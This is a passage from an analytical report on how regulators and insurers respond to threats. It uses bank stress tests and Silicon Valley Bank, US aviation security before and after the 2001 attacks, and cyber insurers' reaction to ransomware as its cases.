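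In the severe scenario, the 19 groups would lose $599 billion over the two years. They would lose 9.1% on their loans, a higher two-year rate than American banks had suffered at any time since 1920, including the Depression. The banks would have about $363 billion of income and reserves, besides their capital, to absorb the losses. Supervisors wanted every bank to finish 2010 with common equity of at least 4% of risk-weighted assets, and a broader measure of capital that includes preferred shares of at least 6%. Nine groups already had enough. The other ten needed $185 billion, almost all of it because they relied too much on preferred shares and too little on common equity. Since the end of 2008 they had already closed $110 billion of the gap through asset sales, share conversions and better earnings than the scenario assumed, which left $75 billion to raise.

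Supervisors normally keep their examinations confidential, but this time they published the method and then, on 7 May, the results for each bank. The ten groups that needed more capital had 30 days to write a plan and until 9 November to have the capital in place. The Treasury had promised to supply it if private investors would not.

Four days after the stress test results were published, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke reported in a speech, *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), that several banks had already announced share issues and that several planned to borrow without a government guarantee. In *Stress Testing Banks* (2013), he described the test as one of the turning points of the crisis, but he was judging his own work, and the economy had recovered in the meantime with a great deal of other government help. A study of share prices by Peristiani, Morgan and Savino,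 who worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, supports the narrower claim that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short but learned something from the size of the gaps.

Losses ran far below the test's severe-scenario assumptions and income ran well above them, according to a 2010 speech from the OCC, the federal regulator of national banks. The test was therefore cautious, but not necessarily accurate. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2009), which monitored the bank rescue for Congress, pointed out that supervisors had released results only for the severe scenario, so outsiders could not compare them with what each bank would lose in the expected recession.

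The Treasury's promise to cover shortfalls probably mattered as much as the loss estimates. A supervisor who finds a shortfall that nobody can fill may start a run on the bank, which is a reason to look less hard. Because public money was available, American supervisors could report a large shortfall with less risk of a run.

### Europe's first tests

European supervisors had no such common fund, and their early results were much milder. In 2009 they tested 22 large banks and published only totals. In July 2010 they tested 91 banks and published results for each. Seven banks fell short, by €3.5 billion in all. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. In July 2011 eight of 90 banks fell short, by €2.5 billion. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed comfortably, but the governments concerned broke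 it up in October.

Investors in 2010 feared that Greece and other governments would not repay their debts, but that year's stress test applied losses only to the government bonds that banks held for trading. Banks planned to keep most of their bonds until repayment, and the test left those at full value. In December 2011 supervisors counted government bonds at market prices and set a higher capital target. The total shortfall came to about €115 billion, 46 times the July figure, because supervisors had changed what they counted and what they required, not because the banks had weakened that much. Investors could learn little about either change from the July figure.

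### From an emergency measure to an annual rule

Congress made stress tests permanent in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the Federal Reserve adopted the detailed rules in October 2012. Bernanke reported in 2013 that the 18 groups then in the test had raised their common equity from 5.6% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2008 to 11.3% at the end of 2012. He also wanted the scenarios to stay harsh in good years, so that banks would build capital before they needed it.

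Since October 2020, the test has set each bank's capital requirement through the stress capital buffer. The Federal Reserve calculates the buffer by adding a year of planned dividends to the fall in the bank's capital ratio in the severe scenario. The buffer is at least 2.5% and is added to a 4.5% minimum, with a further surcharge for the largest banks. In the example above, the bank's capital ratio fell 5.2 points, from 7% to 1.8%. With dividends worth 0.3% of its risk-weighted assets, its buffer would be 5.5% and its requirement 10%. If it moved its lending into riskier loans, the next test would raise its requirement without anyone proposing a new limit. A danger that the scenario or the models leave out would not change the requirement.

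Banks began to report large mortgage losses in mid-2007. The American government had accepted by October 2008 that banks lacked capital, because it started to supply some, so the recognition lag was about fifteen months. The delays after that varied widely from rule to rule, so the timing of the response depends on which rule one dates.

| Rule | Adopted | In force | From mid-2007 to in force |
|---|---|---|---|
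| One-off buffer for 19 groups | May 2009 | November 2009 | About 2⅓ years |
| Annual tests under Dodd-Frank | October 2012 | March 2013 | Nearly 6 years |
| Stress capital buffer | March 2020 | October 2020 | Over 13 years |

The last row overstates the delay, because the Federal Reserve could already object to the dividends of a bank that did badly in the annual test. The first row shows how quickly a government can act in an emergency, with a decision lag of seven months and an implementation lag of six. Even so, the common estimate came late. According to Bernanke's 2009 speech, the 19 groups had already recognised losses of about $325 billion, more than half as much as the test projected for the following two years. The re-estimated model of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac suggests that supervisors could have seen trouble in ordinary loan data by the second quarter of 2007, well over a year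 before they accepted it.

A stress test can also go out of date after it becomes a rule. For years the Federal Reserve refused to publish its full models. Bernanke argued in 2013 that banks would copy them and produce a "model monoculture" that could fail everywhere at once. Banks objected that they could not anticipate their results without seeing the models, and their trade groups sued in December 2024. In October 2025 the Board proposed to publish the models for public comment. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, defended the plan on due process grounds in a statement (Federal Reserve, 2025). Barr (2025), another governor, dissented in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, warning that the test would become an "ossified exercise".

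The delay Barr feared came quickly. The Federal Reserve (2026) held every bank's buffer at its existing level until 2027 so that it could consider comments first. Barr (2026) objected in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that this froze requirements at outdated levels. The Board adopted the changes in September by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). OFHEO's record supports Barr's worry about speed, but the parallel is incomplete because the Federal Reserve will ask for comment every year and has far more independence than OFHEO had.

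### The last crisis or the next one

The binding scenario has changed little since 2009. In the 2026 version, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026), unemployment rises to 10% and house prices fall by about 30%. In the severe scenario of 2009, unemployment averaged 10.3% in the second year and house prices fell by a combined 27%. Supervisors have reason to keep testing for deep recessions, since they recur and banks still hold mortgages, but a bank can also lose its capital while the economy is growing.

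Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that lent to technology companies and had more than $200 billion of assets, had invested its customers' deposits in long-dated government-backed bonds when interest rates were near zero. The borrowers were very unlikely to default, but the market value of such bonds falls when rates rise. By the end of 2022 the bonds that the bank intended to keep until repayment were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts, and its equity was $16 billion. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss on the sale of other bonds. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

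In both the 2022 and the 2023 stress tests, short-term interest rates fell to nearly zero or stayed there, which raises the value of bonds or leaves it unchanged. Accounting rules also hid falls in bond prices, because a bank does not record them on bonds it plans to keep until repayment. The 2009 test had taken the same approach and treated Treasury bonds as carrying little or no risk, because supervisors were looking for borrowers who might not repay. That is reasonable as long as the bank can wait for repayment, but Silicon Valley Bank's depositors could withdraw their money at any time.

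Defenders of the tests correctly point out that Silicon Valley Bank never took one. Its first was due in 2024, partly because regulators had relaxed the timetable for banks of its size in 2019. But the 2022 scenario did not include a rise in rates, so earlier inclusion would not have exposed this particular loss. Defenders also argue that a test need not predict the next crisis, because capital raised against a recession can absorb losses of any kind. Bernanke made this point in 2013, when he conceded that scenarios could not cover every risk and gave that as a reason to keep capital healthy. This is the strongest argument for a crude scenario, and it works when the capital ratio records the loss. Silicon Valley Bank's reported ratio of about 12% at the end of 2022 left out $15 billion of losses.

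In February 2023, a month before the failure, the Federal Reserve added an exploratory shock with higher inflation and interest rates, but applied it only to the trading books of the largest banks. In 2024 it ran exploratory scenarios for all the banks in the test, including one in which rates rose and banks suddenly had to pay depositors more. The results did not affect any bank's capital requirement.

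The test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, despite its faults, had included a large rise in interest rates because the 1992 law required one. But the law capped the new rate at 75% above the average of the previous nine months. With ten-year rates at about 1.5%, as in 2021, the scenario would have stopped at roughly 2.6%, and actual rates passed 4% within a year. A formula tied to recent conditions produces a mild shock after a calm period, which is the weakness Haldane found in banks' models.

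Silicon Valley Bank tested itself for higher interest rates, and the results exceeded its own risk limits. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, the bank changed its assumptions in April 2022 about how long depositors would stay, and the measured risk fell even though the bank had sold no assets.

Haldane's 2009 speech endorsed a "reverse" stress test, which starts from the bank's failure and works back to what could cause it. Bonds like Silicon Valley Bank's lose roughly 5% of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rise. The bank held about $90 billion of them, so it would lose about $4.5 billion per point, and a rise of between three and four points would have been enough to wipe out its $16 billion of equity. This calculation needs no interest rate forecast or economic model, but someone has to consider that interest rates could cause the bank to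 fail, and management has to be willing to act on the result.

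## Deciding on new rules: aviation security and the attacks of 2001

When an estimate broke Silicon Valley Bank's own limits, its managers changed the estimate. An institution that measures a threat honestly still has to choose and adopt a new limit, and the time this takes is the decision lag. The lag is easy to see in aviation security because hijackings happen in public, where officials cannot miss them. American authorities tightened the rules sharply in 1973 and again after 11 September 2001, each time within weeks of one alarming event and after years of smaller warnings.

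### The first universal searches

The first hijacking of an American airliner took place on 1 May 1961, on a flight from Miami to Key West that ended in Cuba. Seven more followed by the end of 1967, and then 124 in the next five years. The rise from about one a year to 25 was obvious without a statistical rule, yet the government did not require airlines to search every passenger until 5 January 1973.

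Until late 1972, airlines and officials relied on lighter measures than searching everyone. In 1970 the major airlines began to scan passengers who fitted a profile, which included men between 15 and 55 and people who paid cash for one-way tickets. Armed air marshals, about 1,200 at their peak, rode on selected flights. Most hijackers wanted only a free trip to Cuba and most passengers came home unharmed, so airlines found it cheaper to give in than to search everyone. Then, in November 1972, three men seized a Southern Airways jet and threatened to crash it into a nuclear research site in Tennessee. The government ordered universal searches the next month.

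There was one hijacking in 1973 and ten in the following three years. Landes (1978), in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, estimated how much of this fall the searches had caused. Using data up to the end of 1972, he related the number of hijackings in each quarter to the chance of capture, the chance of prison and the length of sentences. He then forecast that if airlines had not searched everyone and the chance of capture had stayed at its 1972 level, there would have been 41 to 60 more hijackings from 1973 to 1976 than the 11 that took place.

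Landes tested the view that hijacking was a fad that would have died out anyway, using hijackings in other countries to measure the fad's strength. His model implied that half as many foreign hijackings between 1968 and 1972 would have reduced hijackings in the United States by 15 to 19%, while catching 80% of American hijackers instead of 45% would have reduced them by 55 to 63%. The comparison favours deterrence, although other countries were also tightening their security at the time.

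The effect of the searches is harder to separate from that of a treaty of 15 February 1973, in which Cuba agreed to return or punish hijackers, so Landes gave a range. By late 1976 the searches had added $194 million to security costs, in 1974 dollars. That came to $3.2 million for each hijacking they prevented if they accounted for the whole drop in hijackings, and up to $9.3 million if the treaty accounted for as much of it as it plausibly could. He thought the cost enormous, and he had not counted the time passengers spent waiting.

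### What officials knew before September 2001

By 2001 no one had hijacked an airliner in the United States for a decade. The Common Strategy for responding to hijackings told crews to delay and, if necessary, to do what the hijackers wanted. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement No. 4*, the strategy assumed that hijackers would make negotiable demands and that "suicide wasn't in the game plan". This assumption was reasonable because the longer past hijackings had lasted, the more likely they were to end peacefully. In effect, the industry tolerated an occasional hijacking because it expected each one to do little harm. That tolerance would become reckless if hijackings grew deadlier, and the number of hijackings would not show whether they had.

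Earlier attacks and plots could have alerted regulators to the risk of suicide hijackings. In 1974 a man shot his way onto an airliner at Baltimore, intending to crash it into the White House. French investigators believed that the men who seized an Air France jet in Algiers in 1994 meant to destroy it over Paris. In 1995 police in Manila broke up a plot to bomb a dozen American airliners, and one of the plotters had talked of flying a plane into the headquarters of the CIA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, did consider suicide hijackings in a 2001 industry briefing, but said it had no sign that any group was considering them. Between April and September of that year, the FAA had at least 52 warnings and pieces of intelligence about al-Qaeda, according to JURIST's *Declassified report on aviation security* (2005), but none was specific enough to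 prompt particular precautions.

The government had reviewed aviation security only a few years earlier. After TWA Flight 800 exploded near New York in July 1996, President Clinton set up a commission under Vice President Al Gore, which reported in February 1997. Many people believed that a bomb had destroyed the aircraft, though investigators later concluded that a fuel tank had exploded. The commission concentrated on explosives and also raised the danger of missiles fired from the ground, but its report did not discuss suicide hijackings. It warned that terrorism was "no longer just an overseas threat", yet FlightGlobal reported that the authorities applied most of its recommendations only to international flights. Cost was an obstacle from the start. Regulation (1996), a policy journal, compared the $161 million that the commission requested for baggage scanners with a possible cost of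 $1.9 billion for 3,000 of them, not counting the time that passengers would lose in longer queues.

Officials also knew that checkpoints worked badly. The FAA sent undercover agents through them with dangerous objects, and screeners missed 13% of the objects in 1978 and 20% in 1987. Government auditors reported in 2000 that results had worsened as the tests became more realistic, and that screener turnover averaged 126% a year at 19 large airports. Congress told the FAA in 1996 to certify the companies that employed the screeners. The certification rule was still unfinished nearly five years later, according to the 9/11 Commission (2004).

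The 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement 3* explains that the FAA relied on layers of defence because no single measure was flawless. If four layers each stop seven attackers in ten and fail independently, fewer than one attacker in a hundred gets through. The layers in 2001 did not fail independently, because they were designed around the same assumptions about what an attacker would do. The computer system for picking out suspicious passengers flagged more than half of the 19 hijackers, but it was meant to catch bombers, so the only result was extra care with their checked bags. One hijacker set off two metal detectors in a row. A screener checked him with a hand-held detector and let him board with an unidentified item clipped to his back pocket, according to the commission. The rules allowed small knives anyway, and crews had instructions to cooperate with hijackers.

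### From the attacks to the new rules

The aviation industry had taught for years that hijackers should not be resisted. The people on United Airlines Flight 93 were the first to abandon that doctrine. Hijackers took over the aircraft at 9:28 a.m. Passengers learned by telephone what had happened at the World Trade Center, and they attacked the hijackers at 9:57.

The FAA banned knives of any length before flights resumed that week, and within about a month it was letting airlines fit temporary bars to cockpit doors without the usual approval. The Senate voted for a new security law by 100 to 0 on 11 October. The House of Representatives disagreed about whether the screeners should be federal employees, but President Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on 19 November, 69 days after the attacks. It created the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and gave it deadlines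 so short that many officials doubted it could meet them.

| Measure | Decision | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every checked bag by some method | November 2001 | 18 January 2002 | Met, often by confirming that a bag's owner had boarded |
| Federal screeners at all commercial airports | November 2001 | 19 November 2002 | Met, except at five airports in a trial of private screeners |
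| Explosives detection for every checked bag | November 2001 | 31 December 2002 | Mostly met; Congress gave some airports another year |
| Reinforced cockpit doors | January 2002 | 9 April 2003 | Met by nearly all airliners |
| Secondary cockpit barriers on new airliners | October 2018 | August 2025 | A year late, with exemptions |
| Secondary cockpit barriers on existing airliners | May 2024 | None yet | No rule |

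The TSA met the deadline for screeners by hiring more than 50,000 people in less than a year. Because of the rush, some of them started work before the agency had finished checking their backgrounds. Airports also had to put bulky scanners in their lobbies because there was no time to build them into the baggage system.

The FAA could write a rule for cockpit doors within four months of the attacks because much of the work was already done. The FAA's *Installation and Operation of Flightdeck Installed Physical Secondary Barriers* (2023) traces the January 2002 standard to one that the International Civil Aviation Organization adopted in March 1997 and to the recommendations of an American advisory group. The decision lag was almost five years if measured from the international standard rather than from the attacks.

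### The secondary barrier

A locked cockpit door protects pilots only while it is shut, and on a long flight someone has to open it for meals or lavatory trips. Before the door opens, the cabin crew close a secondary barrier, a folding gate across the aisle. The gate must hold back an attacker for at least five seconds, long enough for someone to shut the door again. The FAA puts the cost of buying and installing one at $35,000.

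United and Northwest fitted barriers to some of their aircraft in 2004, and members of Congress introduced the first bill on the subject that year. Other airlines did not follow, and most of the early barriers later went out of service for reasons the FAA does not know. In 2007 the FAA required airlines to have a procedure for opening the door, which often meant a flight attendant and a galley cart blocking the aisle. Tests by air marshals and the TSA showed that carts and crew could not hold an attacker back long enough. Congress ordered barriers for new airliners in October 2018 and gave the FAA a year to act. The FAA proposed a rule in 2022 and adopted it in June 2023. It covers aircraft built after 25 August 2025.

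A month before that date, the FAA gave the airlines another year, after their trade group pointed out that the agency had not yet certified a single barrier, Shepardson reported for Reuters. The requirement took effect on 25 August 2026 (Kirby, 2026, *ALPA urges FAA to require secondary cockpit barrier retrofits*). The FAA has excused the regional airline Horizon until the end of July 2027 because the manufacturer Embraer needed more time, but it refused a wider exemption for the same family of jets, Airways reported.

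None of this affects the roughly 5,900 passenger aircraft that American airlines already fly. In 2024 Congress told the FAA to consult a committee and then require barriers on those too. The FAA's *Secondary Flightdeck Barrier on Commercial Passenger Aircraft Aviation Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2025) recommends giving airlines at least eight years to comply and exempting regional aircraft. The Congressional Research Service (2024) expected the rulemaking to take about four and a half years from the 2024 law. If it does, and airlines get eight years to comply, the last large airliner will get its barrier in late 2036, 35 years after the attacks.

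Engineering explains only some of this delay. Designs differ between aircraft, and manufacturers could not finish them before they knew the final standard. But the FAA said the two years it allowed for secondary barriers was longer than airlines had to fit reinforced doors, which went onto aircraft already in service. By the time anyone proposed a secondary barrier, the doors had removed much of the danger and no new attack had put pressure on Congress.

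### Why decisions come in bursts

The political scientist Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), described "focusing events", which are sudden and rare, do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and become known to the public and policymakers at the same time. They matter because supporters of existing policy lose the control they usually have over what gets discussed. The attacks of 2001 and the loss of TWA Flight 800 both fit this description. Flight 800 also shows a weakness of making policy in response to such events, because it focused attention on bombs, though no bomb had exploded, while evidence of suicide plots was accumulating in intelligence files.

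Birkland explains which events start a burst of policy change, while Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner, in *The Politics of Attention* (2005), explain why policy moves in bursts at all. If a government adjusted a little to each of many independent signals, the yearly changes in its policies would follow a bell curve. Jones and Baumgartner found that most annual changes in American federal spending since the Second World War were tiny, a few were enormous, and fewer were moderate than a bell curve would predict. They argue that attention is scarce and institutions resist change through committees, consultations and vetoes, so problems accumulate until the pressure overcomes the resistance and the correction is large. They found the most extreme patterns where decisions were hardest to make, in budgets rather than in elections.

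Aviation security before 2001 looks like such an accumulation. The standard for doors was four years old, the rule for screening companies had been in preparation for nearly five, and officials had known for decades that screeners missed weapons. Responses to all three problems came between 70 days and four months after the attacks. On this account, the same institutions produced both the long delay and the quick response, and the speed of that response is little evidence of how well they work.

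Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton appear to predict the opposite in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). They reviewed research on individuals, groups and organisations and proposed that threat makes all of them more rigid. People under threat consult fewer sources and fall back on familiar ideas, and control moves towards the top. This can help if the danger is familiar, since the well-practised response may be right, but it does harm when the environment has changed radically.

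The government created a large agency in 69 days and the industry dropped its doctrine of cooperating with hijackers, neither of which fits the rigidity theory. Other parts of the response do. Congress moved screening from the airlines to a single federal agency, and the new rules concentrated on repeating the defence that had failed, down to confiscating nail scissors. On 22 December 2001 a passenger flying from Paris to Miami tried to light explosives hidden in his shoes, which metal detectors could not find. Crew and passengers overpowered him. The two theories are compatible if a shock determines how much an institution decides and rigidity narrows what it decides about. A single case cannot settle the matter, and much of the research that Staw and his colleagues reviewed concerned individuals and small groups rather than governments.

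### Cost per life saved

Many decisions made in a short time might still produce good rules. Mark Stewart, an engineer, and John Mueller, a political scientist, calculated the cost per life saved for two of these rules. They assumed that without the measures taken since 2001, terrorists would kill about 300 people a year, equivalent to a repeat of the September attacks every decade. They then estimated how much of this risk each measure removed. The percentages and costs below come from Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008), a summary of their paper.

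| Measure | Cost a year | Share of risk removed | Lives saved a year | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced cockpit doors | $40 million | 16.67% | 50 | $0.8 million |
| Federal air marshals | $900 million | 1.67% | 5 | $180 million |

American regulators normally accept a cost of $1 million to $10 million per life saved. Hardened cockpit doors easily meet that standard, and would still meet it if they were a tenth as effective as Stewart and Mueller assumed. Air marshals cost at least 18 times as much per life saved as the standard allows. The percentages behind these results are judgements rather than measurements, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse either result. Stewart and Mueller estimated that all the extra federal spending on homeland security cost $64 million to $600 million per life saved.

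These calculations omit most of what passengers lose. Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon, in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel* (2007), separated the effect of baggage screening from the general fear of flying by using the fact that airports introduced screening at different times. Baggage screening cut passenger numbers by about 6% overall and by 9% at the 50 busiest airports, while the switch to federal screeners at checkpoints had little effect. Some of the missing passengers drove instead, which is far more dangerous per mile. The economists put the additional road deaths at roughly 130 in the last three months of 2002. At that rate, there would have been more than 500 a year, well above the 300 deaths a year that Stewart and Mueller supposed all the new security was preventing. The figure rests on one quarter and on an assumption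 about how many people switched to driving, so it points to a neglected harm but is not enough to judge the whole programme.

The secondary barrier is much more cost-effective than the marshals. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost‐Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, calculated that barriers break even if they face an attack that would otherwise succeed once in 200 years, while marshals break even only if there are more than two such attacks a year. The government expanded the marshals from 33 to thousands almost immediately but took a quarter of a century to require barriers.

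Official figures on the barrier are less favourable than they should be. The FAA estimated that its 2023 rule would break even if the chance of an attempted attack was 0.66%, which the Congressional Research Service interprets as one attempt in about 150 years. But the FAA got that percentage by dividing the rule's whole cost, $236.5 million over the life of the aircraft, by the $35.7 billion loss from one attack. Dividing the yearly cost of $20.3 million by the same loss gives a yearly chance of 0.06%, or one attempt in about 1,750 years. The committee of 2025 made the same mistake when it argued that regional aircraft should not need barriers. It concluded that barriers would be worthwhile only if there were about 1.5 attempts a year on such aircraft. Spreading the committee's own costs and losses over 25 years reduces this to about one attempt every eight years. That is still a demanding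 condition, since nobody has attempted such an attack in the United States since 2001, but the required rate is one-twelfth of the committee's.

### Deterrence and very large losses

Defenders of expensive security reply that these calculations leave out its main benefit, deterrence. Attacks that marshals deter go unrecorded, and since passengers don't know which flights carry a marshal, marshals may also protect flights they are not on. Landes's study supports the general point about deterrence, because he attributed about 55% of the hijackings prevented to people who gave up before reaching the aircraft.

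His hijackers mostly wanted to stay alive, however. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a rational choice model*, examined hijackings around the world and found that metal detectors and similar measures made new attempts less likely when the hijackers were not terrorists, but found no such effect on terrorist hijackings. An attacker who gives up on aircraft may also attack a train instead, in which case security has moved the deaths rather than prevented them. Stewart and Mueller say their later model includes deterrence, which the Cato Institute's *Are We Safe Enough* describes as "central to the model". On their earlier figures, marshals would have to remove 30% of the total risk to reach $10 million per life saved, almost twice the share they attributed to a locked door on every flight.

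The other reply concerns the size of the worst losses. Deaths from terrorism have a "fat tail", meaning that extreme attacks are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard (2013) estimated that, over the four decades to 2007, the chance of at least one attack as deadly as those of September 2001 was between 11% and 35%. The attacks were therefore not a statistical outlier, and an average taken over a quiet period will understate the danger. But the estimate also poses a problem for the defenders, because it implies an attack on that scale somewhere in the world about once in 90 to 340 years, while Stewart and Mueller had already assumed one a decade in the United States if security had not improved.

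Anyone defending the air marshals has to argue that the loss from an attack would be far greater than the $50 billion Stewart and Mueller later estimated for the 2001 attacks. They could include the wars that followed, which cost trillions. But those wars were decisions of the American government, not direct effects of the attacks, and a country might reduce that part of the loss more cheaply by deciding differently next time. A government may also reasonably pay more to avoid 3,000 deaths in a day than 3,000 deaths spread over a decade, because a single disaster can exhaust its capacity to respond. In a piece published by the Cato Institute, Mueller and Stewart complained that officials also fear the consequences of "failing to overreact", since the public will blame them for an attack but not for wasting a billion dollars.

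The argument about large losses is stronger when applied to a cheap measure taken early. In today's money, the highest of Landes's estimates is roughly $60 million for each hijacking prevented, which looks excessive if the hijacking would only have diverted the plane to Cuba for a night. The attacks of 2001 cost about $12.5 billion for each aircraft seized. If even one in 200 of the hijackings that the searches prevented would have ended that way, the searches paid for themselves. Landes could not have known the 2001 figure in 1978, but the threat against the nuclear site in 1972 and the attempt on the White House in 1974 had already shown that some hijackers had thought of crashing an aircraft into a target.

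## Passing tighter limits to others: ransomware, insurers and regulators

The FAA could order every American airline to lock its cockpit doors, but no regulator had similar power over all the companies, hospitals and town councils whose computers criminals began to hold for ransom in the late 2010s. Many of these organizations first felt the change in threat when their insurer renewed their policy at a higher price and on stricter terms. When an insurer recalibrates by taking on less risk, it leaves its clients with more, and each must decide how to respond.

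### From mass infection to whole organisations

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Early versions mostly spread by bulk email and infected whoever opened the attachment. In October 2019, the FBI's public notice *High-Impact Ransomware Attacks Threaten U.S. Businesses And Organizations* reported that these indiscriminate campaigns had declined sharply since early 2018, while losses had risen significantly. The overall frequency of attacks had stayed about the same, so counting them would not have revealed that criminals were choosing richer targets.

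Criminals had also adopted "ransomware as a service", which *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022) describes as a core team of developers licensing its software to affiliates who carry out the attacks. The model was first reported in 2016 and became widespread in 2019. It gave less skilled criminals access to tools that only experts had used, and some affiliates went after large companies that could afford a large ransom.

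A company with good backups can restore its files and refuse to pay, so criminals began stealing data before encrypting it and threatening to publish it. Check Point Research dates one of the first known cases to November 2019, when a group using Maze ransomware demanded 300 bitcoins, about $2.3 million, from Allied Universal, an American security company. When the company refused, the group threatened to use its stolen data and email details in a spam campaign. Backups don't protect against such threats, so companies that had prepared well for the threat of 2018 were exposed again two years later.

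### Claims rose before prices did

Cyber insurance typically covers the cost of investigating an attack, restoring systems and lost business, and sometimes the ransom itself. Insurers check whether they have priced the risk correctly by the loss ratio, which is claims costs as a share of premiums. For American stand-alone policies, which cover only cyber risk, the rating agency Fitch put the ratio at 34% in 2018 and 47% in 2019, Intelligent Insurer reported. The ratio had been 48% in 2015, so 2019 still looked like an ordinary bad year. In 2020 it reached 73%. The average payment on a closed claim rose from $145,000 to $359,000 that year, according to Carrier Management (2021).

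The average cost of a cyber policy from an American insurer rose by only 0.38% in 2020, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2021), which the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators, compiled from insurers' filings. Premiums for stand-alone policies grew by 28% and the number of policies by 22%, so their average price rose by about 5%. Combined with Fitch's loss ratios, these figures imply that claims costs per policy rose by roughly 60%. Insurers' total income from cyber cover grew by more than a fifth that year, which can look like success even when every new policy is priced too low.

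Part of the explanation is that insurers knew little about the threat beyond their own claims. The GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2021), a study by Congress's audit office, found that historical data were scarce because most attacks go unreported or undetected and nobody gathered the rest in one place. The NAIC's report cites two very different estimates, one that ransomware attacks had grown by 62% since 2019 and another that incidents had risen by 400% in 2020. Competition probably mattered too, because the number of insurers selling cyber cover grew by about 35% between 2016 and 2019, and an insurer that raised its prices alone risked losing clients to the newcomers.

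### From claim to price

If claims had stayed at their 2020 level, an insurer with a loss ratio of 73% would have had to raise prices by 115% to return to 34%, or by 74% to return to the 2015 to 2019 average of 42%. The GAO reported that more than half of the brokers in one survey said their clients' prices rose by 10% to 30% in the last quarter of 2020. Renewal prices rose by an average of 18% in the first quarter of 2021 and 25% in the second. *Ransoming the Insurance Industry* (Banham, 2023) reports that by the third quarter, clients of the broker Marsh were paying 96% more than a year earlier. These figures come from different surveys, so they cannot be multiplied together, but the largest is about what the rise in claims would justify.

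New prices take time to reach clients because most policies run for a year. Jacob Ingerslev, head of cyber risk at the insurer The Hartford, described the twelve-month renewal cycle as a problem the industry would always have (Ingerslev, in *Underwriting Requirements in the New Era of Cyber Risk*). Suppose an insurer with a 73% loss ratio doubles its prices on 1 January, its claims stay the same and its policies renew evenly through the year. Half of the cover it provides that year is still at the old price, so its loss ratio falls to 49% and reaches 36.5% only in the second year.

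Insurers also sold less cover. In some industries they halved their limits, the most they would pay on a policy, from $10 million to $5 million. Many would pay only half of the limit for ransomware. A company with a $10 million policy and an $8 million ransomware loss would once have recovered nearly all of it. With both restrictions, it would recover $2.5 million and bear the other $5.5 million. Its risk profile has worsened even though neither its computers nor the attackers have changed, and its board has to decide whether that loss is still within its capacity.

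The average claim was far smaller than either limit, so halving the limit saved insurers little on ordinary claims. It protected them against rare large losses, especially those from a single attack that hits many clients at once. In July 2021 criminals attacked Kaseya, which sells software for managing computers remotely, and 800 Co-op supermarkets in Sweden had to close because their tills would not open.

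### From claim to condition of cover

For *Between a rock and a hard(ening) place* (2023), Mott, Turner and colleagues questioned 96 people who worked in or around cyber insurance, mostly about the British market, between September 2021 and February 2022. All agreed that insurance had become harder to get, particularly from 2020. One described clients as "paying twice as much for half the cover", which is four times the price per pound of cover.

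Insurers had also begun to demand particular defences. They chose these mainly from the experience of underwriters, claims handlers and the specialists who clean up after attacks. For example, if claims handlers keep finding that intruders entered through remote logins protected only by a password, underwriters add a question about remote logins to the application form, which every client must answer at the next renewal. The most common demand was multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. Others were offline backups, prompt repair of software flaws, networks divided into sections, and software on each machine that detects and blocks intruders. Interviewees considered the British government's certificate, Cyber Essentials, too basic for all but small organisations.

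Insurers found it harder to check the answers on their forms than to write the questions. One company truthfully stated that it had detection software on every machine, but it had never switched the software from learning mode to blocking mode. Another had a backup procedure but had not made a backup for eighteen months. Insurers also scan clients' networks from outside, but one scan produced an urgent warning about a network that a security firm had deliberately left open for training. A proper assessment costs at least £15,000, according to one specialist, and most organisations' policies cost little more than that. Insurers therefore settle for weaker evidence, and adding a control to the form does not end the delay in putting it into practice.

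Some underwriters wanted to be able to reduce cover between renewals. If the insurer found a serious software flaw in a client's system, the client would have to repair it within a fixed time or lose some or all of its cover for attacks that used the flaw.

### Whether the controls reduced losses

A falling loss ratio does not prove that the controls worked, because an insurer that doubles its prices halves the ratio even if its claims stay the same. Insurers also turned away applicants with weak defences, so a better record among the remaining clients would partly reflect that selection.

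The direct evidence that insurers' requirements reduced ransomware losses is mostly opinion. Mott and colleagues concluded that insurers had raised their clients' security standards, but they did not measure losses. John Farley of the broker Gallagher told Banham that ransomware losses were somewhat less severe in 2022, and he credited insurers' strict requirements. He sells insurance and did not compare similar clients with and without the controls. The case for the controls rests mainly on how attacks happen. In May 2021, criminals got into the fuel company Colonial Pipeline through an old remote-access account that had a password but no second factor, the gap insurers most often asked clients to close. Colonial had cyber insurance at the time, so buying a policy had not been enough to close the gap.

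Insurance may even attract attacks. A member of the REvil gang called insured organisations "one of the tastiest morsels", and an operator of the LockBit gang thought they were almost guaranteed to pay. In a survey of 5,600 professionals by the security company Sophos, 89% of organisations that ransomware had recently hit had cyber insurance, compared with 70% of the others, though some victims may have bought their policies after the attack. Mott and colleagues found no clear evidence in earlier research that insured organisations take less care. Still, cyber insurers, unlike those that cover houses against hurricanes, have to worry that the threat will seek out their clients.

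### A higher estimate or depleted capital

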